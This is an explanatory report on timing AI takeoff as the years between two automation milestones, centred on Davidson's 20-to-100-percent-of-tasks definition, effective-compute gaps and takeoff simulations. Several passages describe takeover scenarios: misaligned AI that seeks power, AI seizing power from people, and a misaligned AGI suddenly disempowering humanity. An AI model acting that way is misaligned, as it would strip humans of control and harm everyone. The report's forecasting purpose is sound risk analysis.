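# Measuring AI takeoff as the time between two automation milestones

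## What it means to time takeoff between two milestones

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being partly useful to being able to do all human cognitive work, or more. The research group AI Impacts describes it more loosely as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and says the criteria for takeoff having occurred are usually ambiguous. One way to remove some of the ambiguity is to choose a lower and a higher level of AI capability and count the years between the arrival of each. The shorter this milestone interval, the faster the takeoff.

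Much of the debate about advanced AI has concerned a different quantity, the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study published by the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) defines AGI as AI that can perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A cognitive task here is any part of work that a person could do remotely or does with the brain. Even plumbing includes some, such as looking at a leak and choosing how to fix it.

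A date for AGI doesn't specify how fast AI will improve before then. Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2040. One expects AI to be able to do a fifth of all cognitive work by 2030 and the rest gradually over the next ten years. The other expects AI to reach that first fifth only in 2039 and to be able to do the rest within a year. The time between the first fifth and AGI is ten times longer in the first forecast than in the second.

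People who agree on when AI will reach a milestone can still disagree widely about what follows. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On a fast view, AI then improves itself far beyond human ability within months, and soon afterwards produces technologies that people would have needed centuries to invent. On a slow view, the self-improvement takes years because machines must first take over the physical work of making AI as well. Cotra suspects that most people who worry little about AI risk expect no takeoff at all, perhaps only somewhat faster research.

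The date and speed of takeoff do affect each other, though. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* finds that, for a given amount of computation needed to train AGI, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because useful weaker systems appear earlier and help to build it. It also gives practical reasons for caring about speed. A fast takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and less time for other companies and countries to catch up with the leader.

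### The start, the end and what counts as arriving

A milestone interval requires a start, an end, and a test for whether each has been reached. Davidson knows of no very principled way to choose the start and end. One could count the years from when world output grows at 5 percent a year to when it grows at 20 percent. One could also start when people and AI together produce twice the cognitive output that people would produce alone, and stop when they produce ten times as much. Someone concerned about catastrophe might prefer to measure from the first misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) that blatantly seeks power to the first that would cause an existential catastrophe. This last interval is arguably the most important, but Davidson's model does not forecast it directly. A forecaster would first have to translate both milestones into something the model can calculate,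 such as a share of tasks or a growth rate.

The test for whether a milestone has been reached is easier to overlook. The weakest test is that some system in a laboratory has the capability. Davidson's is slightly stricter. He requires that AI can "readily" perform the task, meaning that adapting workflows to the AI would be profitable and organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority.

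If AI can perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world has only enough computing power to run one copy, it cannot replace the people who do those tasks. Davidson therefore says that AI can readily automate a task only when AI can readily perform the task and there is enough computing power to replace everyone now doing it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can readily automate email once it can write more than a billion a day of similar quality.

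Neither test requires that anyone uses the AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when its effects on productivity, labour markets or security become measurable. They note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the same delay will apply to AI.

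Davidson therefore distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff, and either can be longer. Suppose AI reaches the start milestone in the laboratory in 2030 and the end milestone in 2033. If actual use lags by five years at both, impact takeoff also lasts three years, from 2035 to 2038. The two takeoffs differ in length only if the delay differs between the milestones. With a delay of two years at the start and ten at the end, perhaps because regulators grow more cautious, impact takeoff lasts eleven years. With four years at the start and two at the end, perhaps because more capable AI is easier to install, it lasts one. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important and harder to forecast, since it depends on regulation, physical equipment and the work of fitting AI into organisations, so the best-known milestone intervals measure capability.

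### Measuring the distance in effective compute

To calculate the time between two milestones, a forecaster needs a measure of how far apart they are. Davidson uses effective compute, which is the physical computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. If a company trains a new system with ten times as many FLOP as the last one, and its algorithms are ten times as efficient, effective compute rises a hundredfold. Forecasters count such increases in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so this is an increase of two OOMs. In this framework, an OOM from more computation is interchangeable with an OOM from better algorithms.

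Spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms multiply together to give effective compute, which means that their growth rates add. Once a forecaster knows the sum, the time follows:

time between milestones = distance between milestones / average speed

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which, with the algorithms of 2020, some weaker AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and AGI would take 10^36, a gap of six orders of magnitude (OOMs). In the example, spending on the largest training run grows at 30 percent a year, the computation that a dollar buys at 40 percent, and algorithmic efficiency at 40 percent. These rates are continuously compounded, so they sum to 110 percent, which roughly triples effective compute each year. That is a little under half an OOM per year, so six OOMs take about 13 years.

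The division is simple, but its inputs are hard to establish. The method assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed. If AGI needs a kind of algorithm that no amount of computation could replace, the distance in orders of magnitude has no clear meaning. Davidson also leaves out data and training environments, which may grow faster or slower than computation.

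### Measuring the distance in human-only time

The distance can also be expressed as the time people would need to cover it without help from AI. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine a company that has just reached the first milestone and must get to the second with a fixed number of researchers, a fixed stock of hardware, and no AI speeding up its research. The time this would take is the human-only time. Because the researchers would make the easier improvements first, an estimate has to include the growing difficulty of the later ones.

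The speed is then the AI R&D speed-up, which is how many times faster AI software progresses with AI help than with human researchers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it the progress multiplier. By their definition, it is 5 if a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without any AI built after 2024. If two milestones are five years of human-only progress apart and the speed-up stays at 5 throughout, getting from the first to the second takes one calendar year.

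In practice the speed-up will change along the way, so the word "average" in the relation needs some care. Suppose the speed-up is 2 over the first half of those five human-only years and 8 over the second half. The ordinary average is again 5, but the first half takes 1.25 years and the second about 0.3, for a total of nearly 1.6 years rather than the one year that a constant speed-up of 5 would give. The slow half takes up more of the actual time, so it counts for more in the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland handle this by estimating the speed-up at each milestone and simulating a gradual change from one value to the next.

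Results in the two units are not directly comparable. Davidson counts growth in effective compute that comes from buying more chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume no increase in training compute, so their interval measures what better software could do alone.

### Why the speed rises

Both methods have to account for AI taking part in the research that produces the next AI. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland describes a loop in which more capable systems do research faster, which makes them more capable again. A forecaster who assumes that progress will continue at today's speed will therefore tend to overestimate the time between the milestones.

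Davidson uses an idea from growth economics to estimate how much partial automation helps. If AI takes over half of the tasks in a research field and keeps up with the people who used to do them, those people can move to the other half. Each of the remaining tasks then gets twice the labour, and total output doubles. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). This multiplier rises slowly at first and then steeply, from 1.25 when AI does 20 percent of the tasks to 2 at 50 percent, 4 at 75 percent and 10 at 90 percent. It is a minimum because a company can run many more copies of an AI than it had employees, and so get more of each automated task done than before. However, the formula assumes that researchers move to their new tasks without delay, which they may not do in practice.

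The tasks that AI cannot yet do slow the loop, so a huge gain in one activity can produce only a modest gain overall. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI makes coding about a hundred times faster, but they expect research as a whole to speed up by far less, because researchers must still wait for experiments to run and then decide what the results mean. If coding had taken up half of a project's time, making it instantaneous would at most double the pace. Diminishing returns also slow the loop, because faster research reaches the hard problems sooner. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over how strong these two effects are.

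### Where to start the clock

An older definition, in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, timed takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Another, in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), used world output rather than capability milestones, and defined a slow takeoff as one in which output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one.

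Measuring takeoff from a point before human-level AI includes the years when AI already has large effects but cannot yet do everything. Davidson chose such a start believing that the larger disagreement is over how long those years will last. AI also begins to speed up its own development during those years, so measuring from AGI misses the slow early part of the acceleration. The choice of starting milestone can also mislead. Cotra notes that people with the very shortest AGI forecasts often have a milder version of AGI in mind, which makes their expected takeoff from AGI to radical superintelligence look longer than it otherwise would.

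These are the main intervals that forecasters have put numbers on since 2023:

- **20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks.** Davidson's interval runs between the points at which AI could readily automate these two shares of the work.
- **Superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI).** Kokotajlo and Lifland start with AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, only much faster and in many copies. They end with AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.
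- **Automated Coder to ASI.** AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the superhuman coder with a different milestone for the full automation of coding.
- **Automated Coder to TED-AI.** This interval stops earlier, at AI that equals or surpasses the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work.

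## The 2023 definition: from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks

Davidson counts the years from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so "20 percent of tasks" does not mean a fifth of all jobs or a fifth of all hours worked. A reader who interprets it in either of those ways may put the start of takeoff years too early or too late.

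### Which tasks count, and for how much

Davidson counts nearly all office work and much manual work as cognitive. In a note to Open Philanthropy's edition of the study, he includes even a plumber's second-to-second decisions and excludes only the purely physical part of the job, which requires a body. AI could therefore reach 100 percent even if no useful robots existed, because people could do the physical work while AI made the decisions.

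A task is also much smaller than a job. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives proofreading a document and checking a mathematical proof as rough examples, but each of these has subtasks, which have their own subtasks. Davidson uses "task" to mean the smallest of these. AI can either do such a task or not, so he never has to count one as partly automated.

To add the pieces up he uses pay:

weight of a task = pay people earn while doing the task / all pay people earn

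Suppose an economy has two workers. A lawyer earns $100 an hour and spends ten hours a week drafting contracts and thirty advising clients. A clerk earns $20 an hour and spends forty hours a week entering data. Of the $4,800 they earn each week, $1,000 (21 percent) comes from drafting and $800 (17 percent) from data entry. AI that could draft the contracts would pass the 20 percent mark, but AI that could enter the data would not, even though data entry takes up half of the hours worked and drafting only an eighth.

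Davidson fixes the weights at their 2020 values because automation changes them. Once machines can do a task cheaply and in bulk, it tends to make up a smaller part of the economy, as food production now does, while tasks that resist automation, such as those in health care and education, make up a larger part. If tasks were weighted by current pay, the share of work that AI can do might hardly rise even as AI became able to do one task after another, because each task would lose much of its weight soon after AI took it over.

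He also applies the definition to AI research alone, where a task's weight depends on how much it contributes to progress in software or chips. He expects AI to automate this work more easily than work in the economy as a whole. By the time AI can do 20 percent of tasks in the whole economy, it might already do 40 percent of AI research tasks.

### Performing a task and automating it

The word "readily" excludes many impressive demonstrations. Suppose an AI could settle insurance claims, but only after an insurer spent three years converting its records. By Davidson's one-year test, the AI can't readily perform the task. If it would take six months and pay for itself, the task already counts, even if no insurer has begun the conversion.

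Automating a task also requires enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does it, and that number can rise as other tasks are automated. If AI takes over writing email and the people who did it move to programming, automating programming then requires more copies.

The 100 percent milestone differs from AGI only in that the world must be able to run enough copies, while AGI exists as soon as the world can run one. Davidson finds that this requirement usually changes the length of takeoff by less than a year, because training an AI takes so much more computation than running it. On his best guesses, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time someone trains the first. The requirement matters more if AGI takes little computation to train, since there may then be too few computers to run it widely.

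### Why the clock starts at 20 percent

Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent "fairly arbitrary" in his notes to the Open Philanthropy edition, but he has reasons for avoiding much lower and much higher figures. AI might reach 5 percent through a few isolated successes, such as automating driving, which would be weak evidence of its abilities elsewhere. At 50 percent, AI might already be transforming the world, so a measurement starting there would miss much of the takeoff.

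Davidson calculates that, in a simplified economy without machinery or buildings but with unlimited copies of the AI, automating 20 percent of tasks could as much as double output, and automating 50 percent could multiply it by eight. The starting milestone should clearly come before output has grown several times over, but these reasons would support 15 or 30 percent about as well as 20.

Davidson attaches a sum of money to the start. World output was about $100 trillion a year when he wrote, and about half of it went to workers. A fifth of that half is the value of the work that AI could take over:

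$100 trillion × 1/2 × 1/5 = $10 trillion a year

This is how much AI could add to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. The wages of displaced workers count as a gain because those workers would go on to do something else. The formula for output in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives nearly the same answer. Automating a fifth of the tasks raises cognitive output to at least 1.25 times its old level, by the same rule as in research. Because labour accounts for half of output in the formula, output rises by a factor of the square root of 1.25, or about 12 percent, which is $12 trillion.

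The $10 trillion estimate is rough. Davidson admits that it is a little high, since some of the $50 trillion pays for physical work. If $40 trillion pays for cognitive work, a fifth is $8 trillion. But AI would be cheaper than the people it replaced, so firms would probably have it do more of each task than people had done. AI would also speed up investment and technological development. The $10 trillion would show up in total output rather than in the accounts of AI companies, because customers spend a smaller share of their money on a task as AI makes it cheap.

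### What the 100 percent end implies

At the end of the interval, AI could replace all human cognitive work, either as a single system or as many narrow AIs that together cover every task. Davidson thinks his model fits the second case better. He also believes that by then AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to.

For someone mainly worried about that danger, 100 percent is probably too late an endpoint. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that AI would first have to do nearly all the tasks in at least one broad field, such as hacking, social manipulation or AI research. Such an AI could probably do more than 70 percent of all cognitive tasks. The time available to prepare could therefore end well before AI reaches 100 percent.

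People have already automated more than 70 percent of the tasks of 1700 without any explosion in growth, but Davidson argues that the effect of automation on this scale depends on how long it takes. In the growth models he has seen, automating 90 percent of tasks makes output per person at least ten times as large. A tenfold rise means growth of less than 1 percent a year if it is spread over 300 years, and about 26 percent a year if it happens over ten. He adds that full automation differs in kind from partial automation, because as long as people must do the last tenth of the work, their number limits how much the economy can produce. Many growth models show growth accelerating only once that limit has gone.

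### The alternative of timing economic growth

Davidson could have avoided counting tasks by measuring how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent, or to 30 percent in his summary. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5 percent growth and in under three years at 30 percent.

A great advantage of this measure is that statisticians already collect the figures. Growth of 5 percent would also stand out, since the five-year average last exceeded that rate in 1974, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. A forecaster would have to exclude recoveries from wars and disasters, but Davidson sees few other things besides AI that could cause such an acceleration.

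Davidson set the measure aside because AI could improve enormously while output barely responded. No amount of thinking can replace the materials and equipment that go into a house, so an increase from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than double. In the full report, he guesses that even unlimited AI labour would only quadruple output if machinery and technology were held fixed. In the summary, he puts the limit at about six times and calls his estimate of these bottlenecks a wild guess. Output may also respond only long after a laboratory has built something dangerous.

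Christiano's measure, which compares successive doublings of world output, removes the need to choose two growth rates. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, the second doubling is three times as fast as the first and the third is four times as fast as the second. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast, and he calculates that none of the five doublings since 1913 reached a ratio of 2. But this measure, too, registers AI only once AI has changed the economy. This is a serious fault for measuring what AI can do, but hardly one for measuring how quickly people's lives will change. Davidson reports output-based measures alongside his main one.

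### How serious the weaknesses are

In his notes to the Open Philanthropy edition, Davidson concedes four weaknesses in counting tasks. The share of tasks AI can do is hard to measure, the set of tasks changes, the definition doesn't specify how much the AI costs to run, and AI's ability to do one task may depend on whether it already does related ones.

The most serious problem in checking a forecast is measurement. A survey would have to divide the world's work into its smallest pieces, find out what people earned from each in 2020, and judge whether firms could profitably hand each one to AI within a year, even though most firms haven't tried.

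AI revenue gives a rough estimate of the share of tasks AI can readily automate. By the arithmetic above, each 1 percent of tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion a year. When Davidson wrote, estimates of the market for AI ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that the share was less than 1 percent. He did not know how reliable the estimates were, and AI may add more to output than its makers earn from it. This method can distinguish 1 percent from 20, but probably not 15 from 25. The problem doesn't arise in the model, because Davidson assumes how much training each share of tasks requires. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges the risk that such measures are made-up concepts that come from a growth model and have no grounding in reality.

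The appearance of new tasks matters less, at least if takeoff is short. By 2040 some people will earn a living from work that did not exist in 2020, and AI that can do everything people did in 2020 might be unable to do it. Davidson grants that this objection has some force, and his model partially addresses it by treating new work as new uses for old tasks that AI can't yet do. An economy has little time to create new kinds of paid work in three years, but it could create a great many in thirty. People in 2020 also learned unfamiliar jobs, so AI at the 100 percent mark should be able to learn many of the new ones.

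Davidson leaves out cost because he expects AI to be cheaper than a person by the time it can do the person's work. A common estimate for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second. An Nvidia A100 chip did about a tenth of that and rented for $1 an hour, so renting the equivalent of a brain would cost $10 an hour. That is cheap for a lawyer's work but about twice the world's average income, which Davidson puts at about $10,000 a year, or roughly $5 an hour for full-time work.

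Davidson's other figures imply a higher cost. His central guess is that AGI running on 2020 algorithms would need 10^17 operations a second, which would cost $1,000 an hour at the same rental price. Chips and algorithms would together have to become a hundred times more efficient to bring this down to $10. He expects much more progress than that before AGI arrives, so on his assumptions cost probably isn't an obstacle. It could become one if AGI came sooner than he expects, or if demand for chips drove up their price. The word "readily" in the definition also rules out some AI that would be too expensive to use, because no firm would profit from replacing a clerk who costs $20 an hour with a machine that costs $1,000 an hour.

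The usefulness of automating one task can depend on whether nearby tasks are already automated. Suppose one AI can read invoices and another can match them to orders. The second may be of little use without the first, because someone would have to type in every invoice. Davidson does not model such links. If they are common, the share of tasks that AI can readily do may stay low for a long time and then jump. This would delay the start of takeoff and could make the interval shorter than a smooth model implies.

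### From capability to impact

Davidson's interval measures capabilities takeoff. He expects impact takeoff to be slower overall because of delays in deploying AI, which will vary by field. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he suggests that an equipment shortage might hold back new technology without preventing whoever controls AGI from gaining a huge military advantage.

He expects the shortest delays in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no customers who might distrust a machine. Competition could shorten them further. These delays also affect capabilities, because AI speeds up the development of better AI only if researchers use it. Banning the use of AI in AI laboratories could therefore slow capabilities takeoff a great deal, while a ban in hospitals would do little to slow it.

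The same delays could also make impact takeoff very sudden. Caution and regulation could keep AI out of most workplaces for years while its abilities grow. Once AI is well above human level, it might remove these obstacles, either by helping people to install it much faster or by taking power from them. Most of its effect on the world would then arrive at once. In the extreme case that Davidson describes, regulation prevents almost any economic impact until a misaligned AGI suddenly disempowers humanity.

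AI's economic effects might then come too late to serve as a warning. Davidson expects the gap between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year and AI being able to kill everyone to be many years shorter than his model implies. He finds it plausible that the second will come first. Suppose AI could add the $10 trillion in 2030 and becomes able to overpower humanity in 2033, but firms take five years to deploy the earlier systems. The $10 trillion would show up in 2035, two years after AI became able to overpower humanity.

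## The effective-compute gap and the years needed to cross it

In 2023 Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from readily performing 20 percent of cognitive tasks to readily performing all of them, which he calls AGI. He estimated the size of the "effective FLOP gap" between these two milestones and how fast AI development would cross it. The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train the 20 percent system, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). If the gap is 4 OOMs, training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute.

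### How wide the gap is

The gap can't be wider than the distance between existing AI and AGI. Davidson's median guess is that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. He adapted this number from Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, which estimates the computation needed for advanced AI by analogy with brains and evolution. The largest known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less. (His summary gives 7.5 here, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) He also judged that a run 300 times larger, at about 10^27 FLOP, would not produce AI that could do 20 percent of tasks, which lowers the maximum gap to 9 OOMs.

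A ceiling of 9 OOMs leaves a wide range of possible gaps, so Davidson also looks at how quickly AI improves with more training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2 had a year earlier, or 2.5 OOMs. After using both, he guesses that two improvements of that size would take AI from performing a fifth of language tasks to performing all of them, which puts the gap at about 5 OOMs. His guess relies on his impression of two systems that were both far below the 20 percent mark, and the *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that people may be poor at noticing differences in intelligence between systems much less intelligent than themselves.

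Test scores give a similar figure. Lukas Finnveden, whose work the report uses, extrapolated the performance of successive GPT models on a range of language tests. He projected that the models would pass 90 percent on the first test 4 or 5 OOMs before the last. Davidson subtracts about 1 OOM because developers have since found more efficient ways to train models. He then adds 2 because jobs vary more than language tests, which researchers choose partly because they are about as hard as current models can manage. The result is again about 5 OOMs, though the adjustments are nearly as large as the original figure.

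Comparisons with brains suggest a narrower gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimates that a 10 percent larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size takes about 24 such steps, so it would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He thinks that range would cover the gap. An AI model ten times as large also needs about ten times as much training data, so training it takes 100 times as much computation, or 2 OOMs. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the same kind of reasoning applied to that difference gives a gap of 1 or 2 OOMs.

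The brain comparisons extrapolate a modest correlation far beyond the people in whom researchers measured it. They also treat intelligence as a single scale, which Davidson considers the more serious fault. Calculators easily multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. AI might likewise do a fifth of all work by using a few great strengths, such as memory and tireless attention, while still being far from able to do the rest. The comparisons therefore probably make the gap look too small.

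The gap is also narrower because it is difficult to automate only part of a job. Suppose the economy consists of 100 small tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and a firm can't usefully hand over part of a job until AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the tasks in random order, it will be of little use until it can do almost 90 of the 100, and soon afterwards it will be able to do every job completely. Davidson's requirement that firms could adapt within a year strengthens this argument, because a firm with decades to rearrange its work could find a use for AI much earlier.

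The last piece of evidence is the task horizon, which is roughly how long an AI must work before its developer can tell whether a change has made it better. This might be ten seconds for writing a short email and a month for running a research project. If each training example takes a month of work instead of ten seconds, training takes over 5 orders of magnitude more computation. The gap would be at least that wide if short-horizon training were enough for 20 percent of tasks but AGI needed long-horizon training. Davidson doubts how useful the concept is and gives it little weight, unless AGI turns out to need a very large amount of computation to train.

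The *Takeoff speeds report* sets out these judgements with a weight from 1 to 5 for each:

| Evidence | Gap in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs of AGI | sets a ceiling | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | lowers the ceiling | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | about 5 | 4 |
| Improvement with more training | about 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Brain size in animals | about 3 | 2 |
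| Task horizon | over 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | smaller | 4 |

The weighted average of the five numerical estimates is 4.2 OOMs, counting the horizon as exactly 5. The difficulty of partial automation lowers this a little, so Davidson's best guess of 4 fits his table. He considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He would expect a smaller gap of 2 or 3 OOMs if training AGI took only 10^30 FLOP, and a larger one of 5 or 6 if it took 10^38 or more.

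### Eight years from investment alone

To estimate the speed, Davidson first ignores any help from AI. He describes the result as roughly how long takeoff would last if people used the new systems only for demonstrations. The growth of effective compute is then the sum of three rates, each of which people can raise by spending money:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of dollars spent on training

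Software here means the efficiency of training algorithms. The rates apply after what Davidson calls "wake-up", when companies and governments recognise how much AI is worth and invest accordingly. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Like the rates earlier in this report, they are continuously compounded.

- **Software grows at about 31 percent a year.** Davidson expects investment in AI software research to grow at 25 percent, and assumes that each doubling of all research so far doubles efficiency 1.25 times. Data on image recognition implied 2.5 doublings. He halved that because researchers can measure their progress on a standard image test far more easily than their progress towards AGI.
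- **FLOP per dollar grows at about 23 percent at first, doubling every three years.** Each doubling of cumulative research on chips has brought about five doublings in what a dollar buys. Annual research spending might grow at 17 percent after wake-up, but the accumulated total responds slowly, so chips improve much faster only after many years.
- **Spending on the largest training run grows at about 97 percent at first, then 22.** World chip production grows at 22 percent, a guess that draws on the growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and munitions production in the Second World War. The other 75 percent comes from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single run, which must stop once that share reaches a practical limit.

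The initial rates sum to about 150 percent a year, or nearly 0.7 OOMs. Once the share of chips stops rising, the speed falls to about 0.4. If that share can grow tenfold, it takes about three years to do so, and in that time effective compute rises by 2 OOMs in all. The other 2 OOMs then take five years at the slower speed. The total is the same as in Davidson's simpler version of the sum:

4 OOMs / 0.5 OOMs a year = 8 years

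In this calculation, the crossing time also depends heavily on the width of the gap. A gap of 2 OOMs would take only about three years to cross, because the rising share of chips would speed up the whole crossing. At the same speeds, a gap of 1 OOM would take about a year and a half, and a gap of 8 OOMs would take about 18 years.

### How the Full Takeoff Model adds automation

AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work will not be used only for demonstrations. Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, allows AI to speed up the research and economic growth that produce better AI. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents it as a combination of the biological anchors framework with earlier economic models of automation. At each step in time, the simulation does the following:

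1. It multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and training expenditure to find the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts this into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform.
3. It checks whether there are enough chips to run AI on those tasks in place of people.
4. It calculates how much work people, AI and equipment now do together in software research, chip research and the wider economy.
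5. It raises software, FLOP per dollar and spending accordingly, and starts again.

The gap enters in the second step. In the best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20 percent of tasks after a training run of 10^32 effective FLOP and 100 percent after one of 10^36, and interpolation gives the shares in between. If the tasks were spread evenly across that range, each order of magnitude would add another 20 percentage points.

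The effect of automation in the fourth step lies between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is again 1/(1 − x), where x is the share of tasks automated. How far AI can exceed it by doing more of each task than people did depends on how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. On Davidson's best guess, even unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks would raise output by no more than 1/(1 − x)^3:

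| Share of tasks automated | Minimum boost | Maximum boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 | about 2 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 8 |
| 75 percent | 4 | 64 |

The exponent of 3 represents the bottleneck from tasks that only people can do. If a shortage of work on those tasks completely held up everything else, the exponent would be 1 and the maximum would equal the minimum. If other work could more easily make up for the shortage, the exponent would be higher than 3.

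Two other bottlenecks remain even after AI can do every cognitive task. Chip research needs laboratories and equipment, so Davidson guesses that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment would speed it up by at most about 100 times. Software research needs computing power for experiments. The model also accounts for crowding, since twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice the progress.

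In the model, wake-up occurs when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, which corresponds to about $3 trillion a year in potential output. The interval starts later, at 20 percent, so investment is already growing quickly when it begins. AI itself contributes fairly little at that point. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post that predates his similarly titled summary, Davidson guesses that AI would by then have sped up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The higher figure assumes that AI already does 40 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research.

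Leaving bottlenecks aside, the *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that AI starts to contribute more than rising human investment to the growth of software and chip research later in the interval, once AI does about 25 percent of the cognitive tasks involved. For spending on chips, the figure is about 45 percent, because producing more chips depends more on physical equipment.

### From twelve years to three

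Without automation, crossing the gap takes about 12 years in the Full Takeoff Model's best-guess scenario. This is longer than the toy model's estimate of 8 years because the simulation adds constraints such as the crowding penalty and the time needed to replace existing chips. Automation makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast, which reduces the estimate to 5 years.

That factor is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose that tasks are spread evenly across the gap and that AI speeds up progress by only the minimum, 1/(1 − x). Each stretch of the gap then takes (1 − x) times as long as it otherwise would. This fraction falls steadily from 0.8 at the start to zero at the end, so it averages 0.4, and 12 years become 4.8. The agreement is partly luck, since the simulation allows larger boosts than the minimum but also includes diminishing returns, which work against them. Still, the calculation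 shows that the 5-year result doesn't depend on some obscure part of the model.

The best-guess scenario uses a single value for each input. To allow for uncertainty, Davidson used a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the model 10,000 times. The median takeoff time across these runs was shorter than 5 years. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can try their own inputs.

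Some combinations of inputs contradict what people could already observe. If AGI took only 10^29 FLOP to train and the gap were 5 OOMs, AI in 2022 would already have been able to do 20 percent of all cognitive work. Davidson redrew the other inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research on AI software and chips. This removes many wide gaps, lowering the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about 4 years. Davidson also allowed for the possibility that this research is easier to automate than other work, in which case AI is already speeding up its own development considerably when the interval starts. This lowers the median takeoff further, to about 3 years.

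The table gives the results in years, conditional on full automation arriving by 2100. The last column is Davidson's personal forecast, which also reflects factors missing from the model.

| Percentile | Main run | Run with lower AGI requirements | Davidson's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

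These figures apply to tasks in the general economy. For research tasks alone, the main run's median is 4.3 years. The three-year forecast is very uncertain, since even within the main run the 90th percentile is more than fifteen times the 10th.

Most of the change in capability comes near the end of the interval. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time for software in the main run is 2.9 years. It falls to 2.4 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two years left, and 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, with one year left. Progress early in such a takeoff would be rapid but fairly familiar.

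### Which inputs matter most

Davidson also moved each input from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value while holding the others fixed. The computation needed to train AGI made the largest difference, and the effective FLOP gap made the second largest. The crowding penalty in research and the returns to software research ranked next, followed by how much easier AI research is to automate than other work and how strongly the tasks AI can't do hold research back.

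The seventh consideration is how far developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as using a model 30 times larger.

The training needs of AGI come first partly because they limit how wide the gap can be. They also determine how much room there is to increase spending quickly. If AI reaches the 20 percent mark while the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips, a company could raise that share greatly within a year or two. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario in which one company buys most of the output of Nvidia or TSMC for a year and trains a system with 100 times the computation of any before it. If the gap were only 2 OOMs, this increase alone would cross it. One way to prevent such a leap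 is to do very large training runs earlier, while AI is still too weak for the leap to matter, although that might also bring AGI closer.

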